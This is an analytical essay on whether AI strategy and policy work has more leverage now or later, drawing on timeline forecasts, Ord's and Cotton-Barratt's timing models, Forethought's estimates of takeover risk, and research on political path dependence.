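# Is AI strategy work worth more now or later?

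## The question and the argument behind it

AI strategy work is research, advice, coalition-building and advocacy on how governments, companies and others should handle artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. It does not include building or testing AI systems. Some people who do this work think an hour of it counts for more today, while laws, institutions and public beliefs about AI are still taking shape. Others think it will count for more later, when the problems are clearer and AI systems can do much of the thinking.

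AI strategy work includes writing studies. On 30 October 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, published *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* Avi Parrack argued in it that the US seems able to slow down and stay ahead, because its real advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months. The work also includes drafting laws, such as a bill that requires the largest AI developers to report serious accidents and specifies which accidents count as serious. Somebody then has to build a coalition for the bill, perhaps of trade unions, child-safety groups and retired generals who agree on little else. Organisations often combine these jobs. Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition* describes the group's work as researching neglected topics, such as how to prevent AI-assisted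 coups, and then looking for specific people who can put the findings into practice.

*Leverage* is how much one more unit of work changes the expected outcome, given when someone does it and how much other work there is. If V is the value of the outcome and w(t) is the amount of work at date t, then

L(t) = ΔE[V] / Δw(t),

with everything else held fixed. The unit can be an hour or a researcher's year. What counts is the extra unit: a field as a whole can do enormous good while its hundredth analyst on some question adds almost nothing. Leverage can also be negative, if the extra work pushes a decision the wrong way.

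Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, applies the same idea to a slightly different comparison. It compares three worlds, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy in a given world, regardless of how likely that world is. Suppose someone could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world. By the note's estimates, a future without takeover is worth 30 to 50% more in that world than in the 2027 one, so this person has more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by about one and a half points. Even then, they might do better to plan for 2035 if they think that date is much more likely. The now-or-later question instead compares different dates for doing the work, while the date of full automation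 remains uncertain.

"Now" means December 2026, when AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) with a forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

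### Two questions to keep apart from this one

*Timelines* are probability estimates of when AI will transform the world. They affect how much time we should expect to have for later strategy work. If AI companies automate their research in 2027, "later" may mean next autumn. But timelines alone don't determine whether an hour of that work is worth more this winter or next autumn. Someone who expects automation in 2027 could still think the most valuable hours fall in the last few months before it, when the decisions are concrete and AI can help with them. Someone who expects it in 2045 could favor working now because they believe the laws of the next two years will shape everything after them.

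Timeline estimates change so much that it would be awkward for the answer to depend on them alone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The new forecast of 2027 came twelve weeks later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a similar shift by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to get working, and two months later that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession.

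Informed people still disagree today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected reactions to METR's estimate. They ranged from that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, to those of many sceptics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Projections from benchmarks put the length of task that AI can finish with 80% reliability at 33 times what OpenAI's data show and 41 times what Google's show. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. An argument about when to do AI strategy work should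 hold up across most of this range of views.

Philosophers also debate whether the present century is the most influential in history. That debate covers thousands of years and every cause a person might take up, whereas the choice about AI strategy covers perhaps a decade within a single cause. Someone can think that a later century will matter far more than ours and still prefer to draft an AI bill in 2027 rather than 2032, or think that ours matters most and that its decisive year is 2032.

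### The 2017 exchange

An early form of the argument for working now appeared in September 2017, in a reply to Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), which recommended something close to the opposite. Flynn had posted it on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He managed the AI strategy programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, but wrote in his own name. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of what a well-placed person thought in 2017, not of his present view.

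Flynn separated strategy research, the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI, from policy implementation, by which he meant lobbying, communications, allocating funds and the other ordinary work of advancing a policy. He thought the research was holding up everything else. Questions such as how arms races work, or whether one actor or many would end up with advanced AI, were so tangled and ill-defined that very few people could make progress on them. He expected progress to produce questions that ordinary researchers could handle. Their answers would lead to concrete recommendations, and only then could large numbers of people usefully work on policy. Flynn thought nobody could yet say whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI lab, or make developers strictly liable for accidents.

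He worried about acting prematurely because early steps are hard to reverse. A group that has just lobbied a law through will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He was therefore willing to recommend only three or four things to governments: funding safety research, committing to a principle of the common good, avoiding arms races and, more tentatively, paying for joint research projects between governments on fairly neutral ground. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, pointed out that new joint projects might leak information and might politicise the issue more than was wise.

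Flynn thought that once the situation became clearer, there might be only a "very narrow window" for a large, well-organised effort. He urged most of his readers to prepare in the meantime by building skills and getting into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government. This plan depends on the situation becoming clearer before the window closes, and he did not estimate how likely that was.

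A commenter under Flynn's post, klevanoff, agreed with most of it but not with the consensus on holding back. Confidence in any policy recommendation would have to stay fairly low, klevanoff argued, and more research might not raise it enough to justify the delay. Waiting could also mean losing influence, because policy is made through informal networks, and people who gain standing in them early tend to have more influence later, even if their early policies have no lasting effect. Others were also becoming involved. China had released a national AI strategy a few months before, Washington think tanks were hiring for AI programmes, and Vladimir Putin's remarks that month on the strategic importance of AI had caught the attention of American officials. If the careful people made no proposals, governments would adopt an AI policy that somebody had thought about less.

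Klevanoff saw other advantages in starting early. Whoever introduces policymakers to AI can present it as a matter of safety before someone else presents it as a matter of military advantage. A public proposal also gets other people, including critics, working on it during the years it usually takes for research to become policy. And people can learn from a reversible mistake with less harm if they make it early, though klevanoff conceded that they may not know beforehand which mistakes are reversible. Klevanoff ended by saying that the comment was not a call for immediate action, and asked how much uncertainty people should be willing to accept. Another commenter suggested earning a reputation on the AI problems that politicians already cared about, such as job losses, and drawing on it when more general AI seemed near.

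Oddly, both sides of the exchange relied on path dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Flynn took it as a reason to wait, since a wrong step might last, while klevanoff took it as a reason to move, since somebody else's wrong step might last too. They differed in what they expected to happen while the careful people kept quiet. Waiting does little harm if the matter stays open until they are ready, but they could lose the whole opportunity if another group settles it first.

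Klevanoff's prediction that AI would not stay neglected for long has come true. The claim that early standing brings later influence is plausible, but in 2017 it was a hunch, and the comment names no person or group who gained influence this way. The comment also appeals to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or description they meet, but that finding is about individual judgements, and the comment applies it to what governments do over many years.

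### Five premises

Spelled out for 2026, the case for working now needs five premises.

1. Institutions and narratives about AI are still unsettled.
2. They are settling, so later effort will move them less.
3. Powerful actors are gaining the means to resist change and to set the narrative.
4. People working now know enough to push in a good direction.
5. Later work, with better information, more attention and AI help, will not outdo present work.

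"Institutions" covers regulators and laws as well as habits, such as a company letting outsiders test its models before release. A narrative is an account of AI that people take for granted, such as the idea that AI is a race between two countries.

Klevanoff's remark about early standing is an instance of premise 2, the claim that things are settling. Premise 3 goes further than anything in the 2017 exchange. Klevanoff worried that rivals would reach policymakers first, while the present worry is entrenchment, in which a company, a government or a rule becomes harder to change than its current support would explain. Settling and entrenchment often occur together, but not always. A regulator's routines can become fixed without anyone pushing for it, and a powerful company might prefer to keep the rules vague for years because it benefits from the vagueness. In the company's case, premise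 3 would be true and premise 2 would be false for a while.

Suppose that the first three premises are all correct. The conclusion still does not follow, because they concern only how far a unit of work moves things, and leverage also depends on whether the movement does any good. Say that an hour in 2030 will move a given law half as far as an hour today, but that people will understand the problem so much better by then that each bit of movement does three times as much good. The later hour is then worth one and a half times the present one, even though the law has been hardening all along. (The numbers are invented. With a law that hardens faster, or understanding that grows more slowly, the present hour wins.)

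Opponents can therefore accept all the claims about settling institutions and powerful actors. They deny premises 4 and 5, and those who deny only one give different advice depending on which it is. Someone who denies premise 4, that people now know enough, expects a good share of today's proposals to do harm and will want research and very few campaigns, much as Flynn did in 2017. Someone who denies only premise 5 may accept today's proposals but expects a better return later, so they will save money and train people. They may be thinking of *crunch time*, the short period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. A budget that now pays for a few analysts might then pay for a great many AI ones.

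However, the "more attention" in premise 5 can make the next hour of work less valuable even as it makes the world safer. Forethought notes that with more years to prepare, governments and philanthropists will put more resources into reducing the risk of an AI takeover, and that this leaves fewer great opportunities for anyone else. Some work is also hard to postpone, even for a person who rejects premise 5. A candidate for a junior office needs years to rise to a senior one, so anyone who wants an ally in senior office in 2035 has to start supporting candidates well before then.

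## How the date of work changes its value

The best date for AI strategy work depends on the task. Support for junior candidates has to start years ahead, but a clause written around today's language models could be out of date in two years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why the best date varies. He was writing about all the risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, with AI as his main example. He identified five factors, of which four favour early work and one favours late work.

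### Ord's five factors

Ord calls our poor view of distant problems *nearsightedness*. Suppose somebody spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. She couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, but the same ten years would have achieved more if she had waited until the problem was closer. Nearsightedness affects legal drafting at least as much. An AI safety bill written in 2014 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its drafter would have had to guess what the systems would look like and who would build them.

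*Course setting* means finding out that an effort is going the wrong way and redirecting it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists against one particular risk when it should train generalists. In AI strategy, a foundation might hire twenty analysts for five years to work on national legislation, when a month of study would show that they should work on the internal practices of AI companies. Doing the study at the start would redirect a hundred analyst-years, compared with twenty if it were done at the end of the fourth year.

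*Self-improvement* covers skills, habits and influence that last and take little effort to keep up. An analyst who learns how a legislature's committees handle a technical bill can use that knowledge on later bills. Ord also applies the idea to organisations, and thinks it is especially important to lower the chance that an organisation or movement collapses.

*Growth* turns an hour of work now into several hours later. Money in the stock market earns a few per cent a year after inflation, so in two or three decades it buys twice as much labour. Recruiting can work faster because recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work. A training course for AI policy analysts can have this effect if some of the graduates go on to teach. But recruitment levels off once the most easily interested people have joined, and a movement that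 expands too quickly may change its values or fall apart.

The last factor, *serial depth*, applies to work that has to be done in stages, one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Before countries can sign a treaty limiting AI chips, somebody has to work out what inspectors could measure, then engineers have to build the instruments, and then each government will want to see them work. Hiring ten times as many people in the final year would not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

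Nearsightedness is a small problem for money, trained people and political influence, because they can be applied to whatever turns out to matter. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, as they seem to be, the choice of task could change the value of an hour of early work by a factor of a hundred.

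He offered no data for either figure, and he allowed for exceptions. Some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible, and some gives a subject the academic standing that attracts other people. A commenter added that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like talking. In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again and asked readers whether the decade since had supported its claims. One reader wished that more had gone into growth and less into research, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. But a few comments can't establish whether the factor was ten or two.

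Both figures also depend on how much time is left. Ord was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years, because in a survey of 174 experts the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among the leading AI researchers surveyed it was 2050. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, it would take 10 to 24 years to grow tenfold, and would grow by only 21 to 56% in two years. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world in 2028 should therefore expect much less from growth than Ord did, and worry less about nearsightedness, because a closer problem is easier to foresee.

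### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Another commenter in 2014 pointed out an effect that Ord had left out. Suppose AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the first 20. A researcher working now would do a much larger share of all the research if AI arrived in 10 years than if it arrived in 50, which is a reason to start soon.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) expresses this idea mathematically. The paper is about AI safety research, but the same reasoning applies to strategy work wherever its assumptions hold. Here, S is the problem humanity faces if it first has to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and L is the problem it faces if that happens 20 to 70 years from now. People could work on either problem today. The distinction matters for timing because many people will get a chance to work on a problem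 that arrives in 2060, while only those already at work can do anything about one that arrives next year.

For either problem X, p(X) is the probability that we will face it, m(X) is the probability that one more unit of work would solve it, and v(X) is the expected value of that unit. Then v(X) = p(X) × m(X), and so

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [m(S)/m(L)].

Estimating m(X) is hard because nobody knows how difficult the problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose it will take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each of the four tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total, and the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. After 100 researcher-years,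 another one adds about 0.11 percentage points, and after 1,000 it adds about 0.011.

Cotton-Barratt therefore sets m(X) proportional to n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is all the work, weighted by relevance, that people will do on X before they need the solution, supposing that X is the problem they face. And n(X) is the relevance of an extra unit of work done now, which is lower the more we suffer from nearsightedness. (Strictly there is also a constant for how widely the difficulty might range. He drops it because it matters little: if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio changes only by a factor of two.) His model of direct work is then

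v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

Researchers at the institute supplied the numbers. The median of eight estimates of p(S)/p(L) was 0.22, so they thought AI much likelier to come later than soon. Five people estimated each of the other ratios. The median for n(S)/n(L) was 1.5, because we can see better what would help in the near case, and the median for r(L)/r(S) was 10. Multiplying gives

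0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

An extra unit of work was thus worth about three times as much on the earlier problem as on the later one, although the earlier problem was less than a quarter as likely. Most of the advantage came from the expectation that other people would do ten times as much work on the later problem.

This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that wrong, so he built a second model in which growth is everything. Let h(X) be all the work on X up to now. One extra unit raises that stock by a fraction 1/h(X). If the work already done drives exponential growth, then the total at the deadline is higher by the same fraction, and with logarithmic returns a given percentage increase adds the same chance of success however large the total is. Hence

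v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

where 3 is the median of five estimates that more past work had gone into the later problem. On this model an extra unit of work on the later problem is worth about half as much again as one on the soon problem.

The two models differ in what happens to the extra unit of work. In the direct-work model it stays a single unit, and it adds little to the later problem because so much other work will be done on it. In the growth model it has multiplied into r(X)/h(X) units by the deadline. This exactly cancels the dilution, because r(X)/h(X) × 1/r(X) = 1/h(X), so a long wait no longer lowers the value of work on the later problem. The relevance term n(X) also drops out, because the growth model measures only how much later work a unit leads to.

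Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. For AI strategy, the growth model seems too optimistic about the later problem, because the technology itself presumably drew much of the attention that AI policy now gets, and would have done so without the early papers. The model also assumes that growth never levels off, whereas Ord expected it to. But the direct-work model leaves out training and recruitment, which are a large part of what strategy organisations do.

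The estimates behind the medians also differ widely. In the direct-work model, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt accepted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the answer. He concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

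### The same formulas with 2026 forecasts

This illustration keeps the 2015 medians for everything except the probabilities. Suppose AI comes either soon, with probability p, or later. The direct-work ratio is then 15p/(1 − p), which is above 1 if p is above about 6%. The growth ratio is 3p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above 25%. So both models favour the soon problem if p is above 25%, and they disagree if p is between about 6% and 25%.

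"Soon" also needs a new meaning. Twenty years from now is 2046, and few people making plans today would call that soon. Cotton-Barratt chose the boundary by asking where the best strategies start to differ, and invited others to move it. Three recent forecasts each suggest a different place:

- In March 2026 Ord wrote, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that he saw about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years.
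- The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median probability of 80% that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100, in the judgement of most panellists. If it does, the experts put a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039 and an even chance on 2050.
- Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

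| Source of the probability | "Soon" means | p(S)/p(L) | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers, 2015 | within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, for Forethought | within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | by 2039 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | before 2028 | 0.54 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | before 2028 | 1.9 | 28 | 5.6 |

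Ord's odds for five years are almost the same as his colleagues' 2015 odds for twenty years, so the old disagreement between the models is nearly unchanged. The panel's predicted dates are probably too late. Todd found that most kinds of forecasters had underestimated recent progress, and this panel did too. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

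The 10 for r(L)/r(S) is the least trustworthy number in the table because it comes from estimates for a different boundary and a much smaller field. It could be far too low if AI systems come to do strategy research themselves.

To compare an hour now with an hour later, we also need k, the factor by which work on the later problem becomes more relevant if it waits until the problem is closer. Using Ord's 2026 probability, an hour of direct work on the soon problem today is worth 3.75/k times an hour on the later problem in five years. If waiting makes the work ten times as relevant, as Ord guessed in 2014, the later hour is worth more than twice as much. But his guess was about a wait of decades. If five years only doubles the relevance, the present hour is worth nearly twice as much as the later one. Nobody has measured k for AI strategy, and it probably differs a great deal between tasks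 such as drafting technical thresholds and explaining to ministers why the issue matters.

### When the arrival date changes what is at stake

Cotton-Barratt's formulas give success the same value whenever AI arrives. Forethought drops that assumption in its January 2026 note on short and long timelines. Let s be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and u the average value of the future if we avoid one, on a scale where a takeover counts as zero. The expected value of the future is then s × u. Reducing the risk of takeover adds Δs × u, which Forethought calls takeover impact. Improving the future we get if we avoid takeover adds s × Δu, which it calls trajectory impact. AI strategy work does both. A rule that makes a company test whether its models can escape human control mainly raises s, and a safeguard against an AI-assisted coup mainly raises u.

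The note describes how the world might look if AI research is fully automated by each of three dates. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely get there first, governments will have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement will be in place. Groups concerned about AI risk will have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well. By 2035, Chinese developers may have taken the lead, and governments will have had years of practice with AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which gives institutions more warning.

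Two Forethought researchers each estimated u for the three dates by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people takes control of almost everything, that no other catastrophe derails civilisation, that enough people with good values have power, and that those people avoid settling on their values too early and strike good bargains with others. One researcher got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their figures differ by a factor of four or five, mostly because the second researcher thinks good values are much rarer, but comparing the dates requires only the ratio of each researcher's 2035 figure to their 2027 figure. Those ratios are 1.29 and 1.54, which is why Forethought estimates that a future without takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027.

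By the same estimates, the 2035 future is also worth 55 to 90% more than the 2045 one. (The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, which would lower the upper figure to about 75%.) The 2027 future loses value because of the danger that a very few people seize power during a fast and chaotic transition, and the 2045 future loses value because authoritarian governments, above all China's, have more influence.

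Forethought puts little weight on the arithmetic. Its researchers initially expected the latest date to have the best future, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The decomposition is more useful than the numbers because it shows that cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does more good in a world that is otherwise going well.

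Forethought's advice differs by job. People who already know the field and can start today probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI research is automated early, because they don't need years of training and fewer others will be able to help. Funders should focus more on 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work on improving the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours the longest timelines, because we are more likely to avoid a takeover in those and so benefit from the improvements. Much research on concentration of power is work of this last kind, so this part of AI strategy fits poorly with Cotton-Barratt's preference for the soon problem.

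But Forethought also expects people who worry about AI risk to lose influence over time. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies. They would find it harder to reach the decision-makers in a government project, and harder still in a Chinese one. An analyst who thinks the 2045 scenario offers the best chance to improve the future may therefore still have good reasons to start now, while she can still reach decision-makers.

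### Planning for a wide range of dates

In the March essay for Forethought, Ord argues that planners should not pick just one of these dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He thinks a range this wide is the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people, many of whom have wide ranges themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI very early, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

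Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since moved their forecast towards 2027, mainly because of METR's autumn estimate. Ord wrote before that estimate, so his median may deserve some revision. His point about planning would still hold, because even the new forecast leaves a 35 to 65% chance that AI will not surpass top experts before 2028, and a plan that works only in 2027 would be useless in that case.

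Ord uses book writing as his test case. He had hesitated to begin *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that advanced AI might come first, and afterwards he thought there was no time for another. He now considers this a mistake. A book takes about five years from first plans to real influence, and he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. Writing it is still the better choice if its value without a deadline would be more than 1.25 times that of the best quick project. The November forecast gives a 65% chance of such AI before 2028, so a five-year book would keep at most 35% of its value and would have to be worth nearly three times as much as the quick project.

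This calculation overstates the book's value, as Ord partly acknowledges. He adds that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. On Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, it matters considerably more. With Ord's probability, an hour on the soon problem is worth 3.75 hours of the same kind of work on the later one. An hour spent on a book that can only help later therefore has to be worth more than 3.75 hours of ordinary direct work on the later problem, not 1.25. Some books would meet that standard, and Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

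One of Ord's examples is AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was trying to found when the two met about ten years ago. Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments seek their help. Anyone certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2020 would have told Dafoe not to bother. But Ord is choosing from projects that succeeded, and they had time to succeed because advanced AI didn't arrive first.

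Ord thinks governments and the public prepare too little for early arrival, and suspects that specialists in AI risk may prepare too much for it. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected the opposite. He observed that people hate to look silly, and that someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably look as if they wasted their time. For a late arrival, Ord advises relying less on the details of today's politics and technology, and not compromising one's values to please the people now running companies and governments. By 2035 the US will have held two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the industry.

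A reader who agreed with much of this replied in the comments that most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader argued that worlds with short timelines get less attention from others, are better targets because they resemble the present more closely, and are more dangerous. The reader also found it easier to think clearly about concrete, nearby problems. These reasons correspond roughly to Cotton-Barratt's r and n, plus Forethought's point that the stakes vary with the date. But the reader had much shorter timelines than Ord, giving perhaps a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five, though this milestone is related to Ord's rather than the same. Ord's one in five falls in the range where the direct-work and growth models give different answers. The reader's one in two is well above that range, where the soon problem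 is the better choice under both models.

The reader also argued that work aimed at early arrival should carry over fairly well if AI comes late, and do little harm, while work aimed at late arrival tends to carry over less well if AI comes early. The reader conceded that improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover might have more leverage on long timelines, but doubted that most people should work on that. Another commenter disagreed that planning for early arrival does little harm if it proves wrong, because AI companies use the prospect of imminent AI to justify pushing ahead. How well AI strategy work carries over depends a lot on the job. An official who comes to trust an analyst's advice in 2027 may still take it in 2035, but a plan that assigns emergency duties to the staff of today's leading companies will probably be worthless by then.

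## Why early policy choices can last

A law passed in 2027 can matter in 2035 only if it has *persisted*, meaning that the law or something that grew out of it still exists. But its supporters have made a difference to 2035 only if the law probably wouldn't exist then had they lost the vote. Path dependence requires both conditions, and that the vote could easily have gone the other way.

Page suggests in *Path Dependence* (2006) that the American settlement of the West may be a case of persistence without much path dependence. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, but Americans would probably have reached California in large numbers even if nobody had found gold there. American health insurance seems more path dependent. In the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account, which Page retells, Franklin Roosevelt obtained public pensions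 in the 1930s but not national health insurance. During the Second World War, the government stopped employers from raising wages but let them add benefits, so they competed for workers by offering health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it, more employers followed, and health care came to be organized around firms rather than individuals. With slightly different wage controls, Americans might pay for health care differently today.

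*Lock-in* is stronger than persistence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples. A tax can persist for fifty years without being locked in if parliament might well have repealed it in any of those years, and still might. The paper avoids Ord's definition in *The Precipice*, that key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change, because it requires deciding whose ability to change them counts. A dictator, for example, might be free to rewrite the constitution tomorrow but certain never to do it.

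### Two urns

The standard model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Page suggests thinking of the colours as two kinds of institution, markets and bureaucracies. Each time a society picks one kind, it becomes more likely to pick that kind again.

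The share of red balls eventually settles down, but nobody can tell beforehand where. If r of the n balls are red, the expected red share after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n,

which is the present share. The expected final share is therefore the same as the share today. Now suppose somebody slips in an extra red ball. At the start, this raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, or by 0.167. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, the same ball raises it from 50/100 to 51/101, or by 0.005. The early ball has about 34 times the effect.

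Lock-in is gradual in this urn. At the start, every final share of red balls from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Once there are 50 balls of each colour, the final red share has about a 95% chance of being between 40% and 60%, although the next draw is still equally likely to be either colour.

The urn is a poor model of history in that it ignores the order of events, which historians usually care about. Three red draws and one blue draw leave it in the same state whatever order they came in, so Page calls it "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", to show that order doesn't matter. In health policy, by contrast, it presumably mattered that employers' plans spread before anyone had set up a national scheme.

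If each drawn ball is instead put back with a ball of the *opposite* colour, the effect of the early nudge disappears over time. An extra red ball at the start makes red draws more likely, but every red draw adds a blue ball. The expected red share is again 0.167 higher at first, but only 0.006 higher after ten draws and about 0.0001 higher after a hundred. In the long run the urn is always half red and half blue. Page compares this to political backlash. If people who favour market solutions keep winning, people who favour bureaucratic ones may organise harder.

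Self-reinforcement doesn't guarantee that early nudges last, either. In another of Page's urns, both colours reinforce themselves, but one does so much more strongly and takes over almost the whole urn every time. If competition between countries pushed AI policy towards light regulation that strongly, early work for strict regulation would only delay the result. So premise 2 of the case for working now, that AI institutions are settling and later effort will move them less, needs evidence that those institutions behave like Pólya's urn and not like Page's variants.

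### Why politics may reinforce early choices

The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that much of politics behaves like Pólya's urn. He starts from the economist Brian Arthur's account of why some technologies keep an early lead. Setting up a system costs a lot, so people stay with the one they have. They get better at using it, and it becomes more useful as others adopt it. They also back whichever option they expect to win, which helps it win.

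A new AI regulator could benefit from all of these effects. Its staff would learn the job, companies would write software to produce the reports it requires, and auditors would train to its standards. A neighbouring state might copy its forms because firms already know how to fill them in. After five years, a rival design would have to be much better to justify switching.

Pierson thinks the effects that make early choices last are often stronger in politics than in markets. People who dislike a law are still bound by it, whereas a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop. A bad political institution has no competitor to put it out of business, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed, let alone why. People in office can also use their authority to change the rules in their own favour.

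Politicians have short time horizons, because the drawbacks of switching to a better policy usually come before the next election and the benefits after it. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, dismissed fixing Social Security's long-term finances because he didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. People who design institutions also often deliberately make them hard to undo, because their rivals may soon be in power.

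A *critical juncture* is a period when a country could still take any of several paths, after which feedback keeps it on the one it took. In Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's study of Europe, conflicts at such moments divided voters, parties organised around the divisions, and the party systems then "froze". Pierson adds that a small event at the right time can have lasting effects, while a large event that comes too late may achieve nothing. He doesn't claim that any path is permanent. Change continues within limits until something disrupts the feedback, and governments can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did when it adopted metric units.

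The evidence Pierson cites is stronger for persistence than for path dependence. For example, Theda Skocpol traced the American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. This shows that very large organisations can last, but the United States might have ended up with ten rather similar organisations whatever happened in their early years. Pierson acknowledges that path dependence is hard to test when there are few cases and many possible causes.

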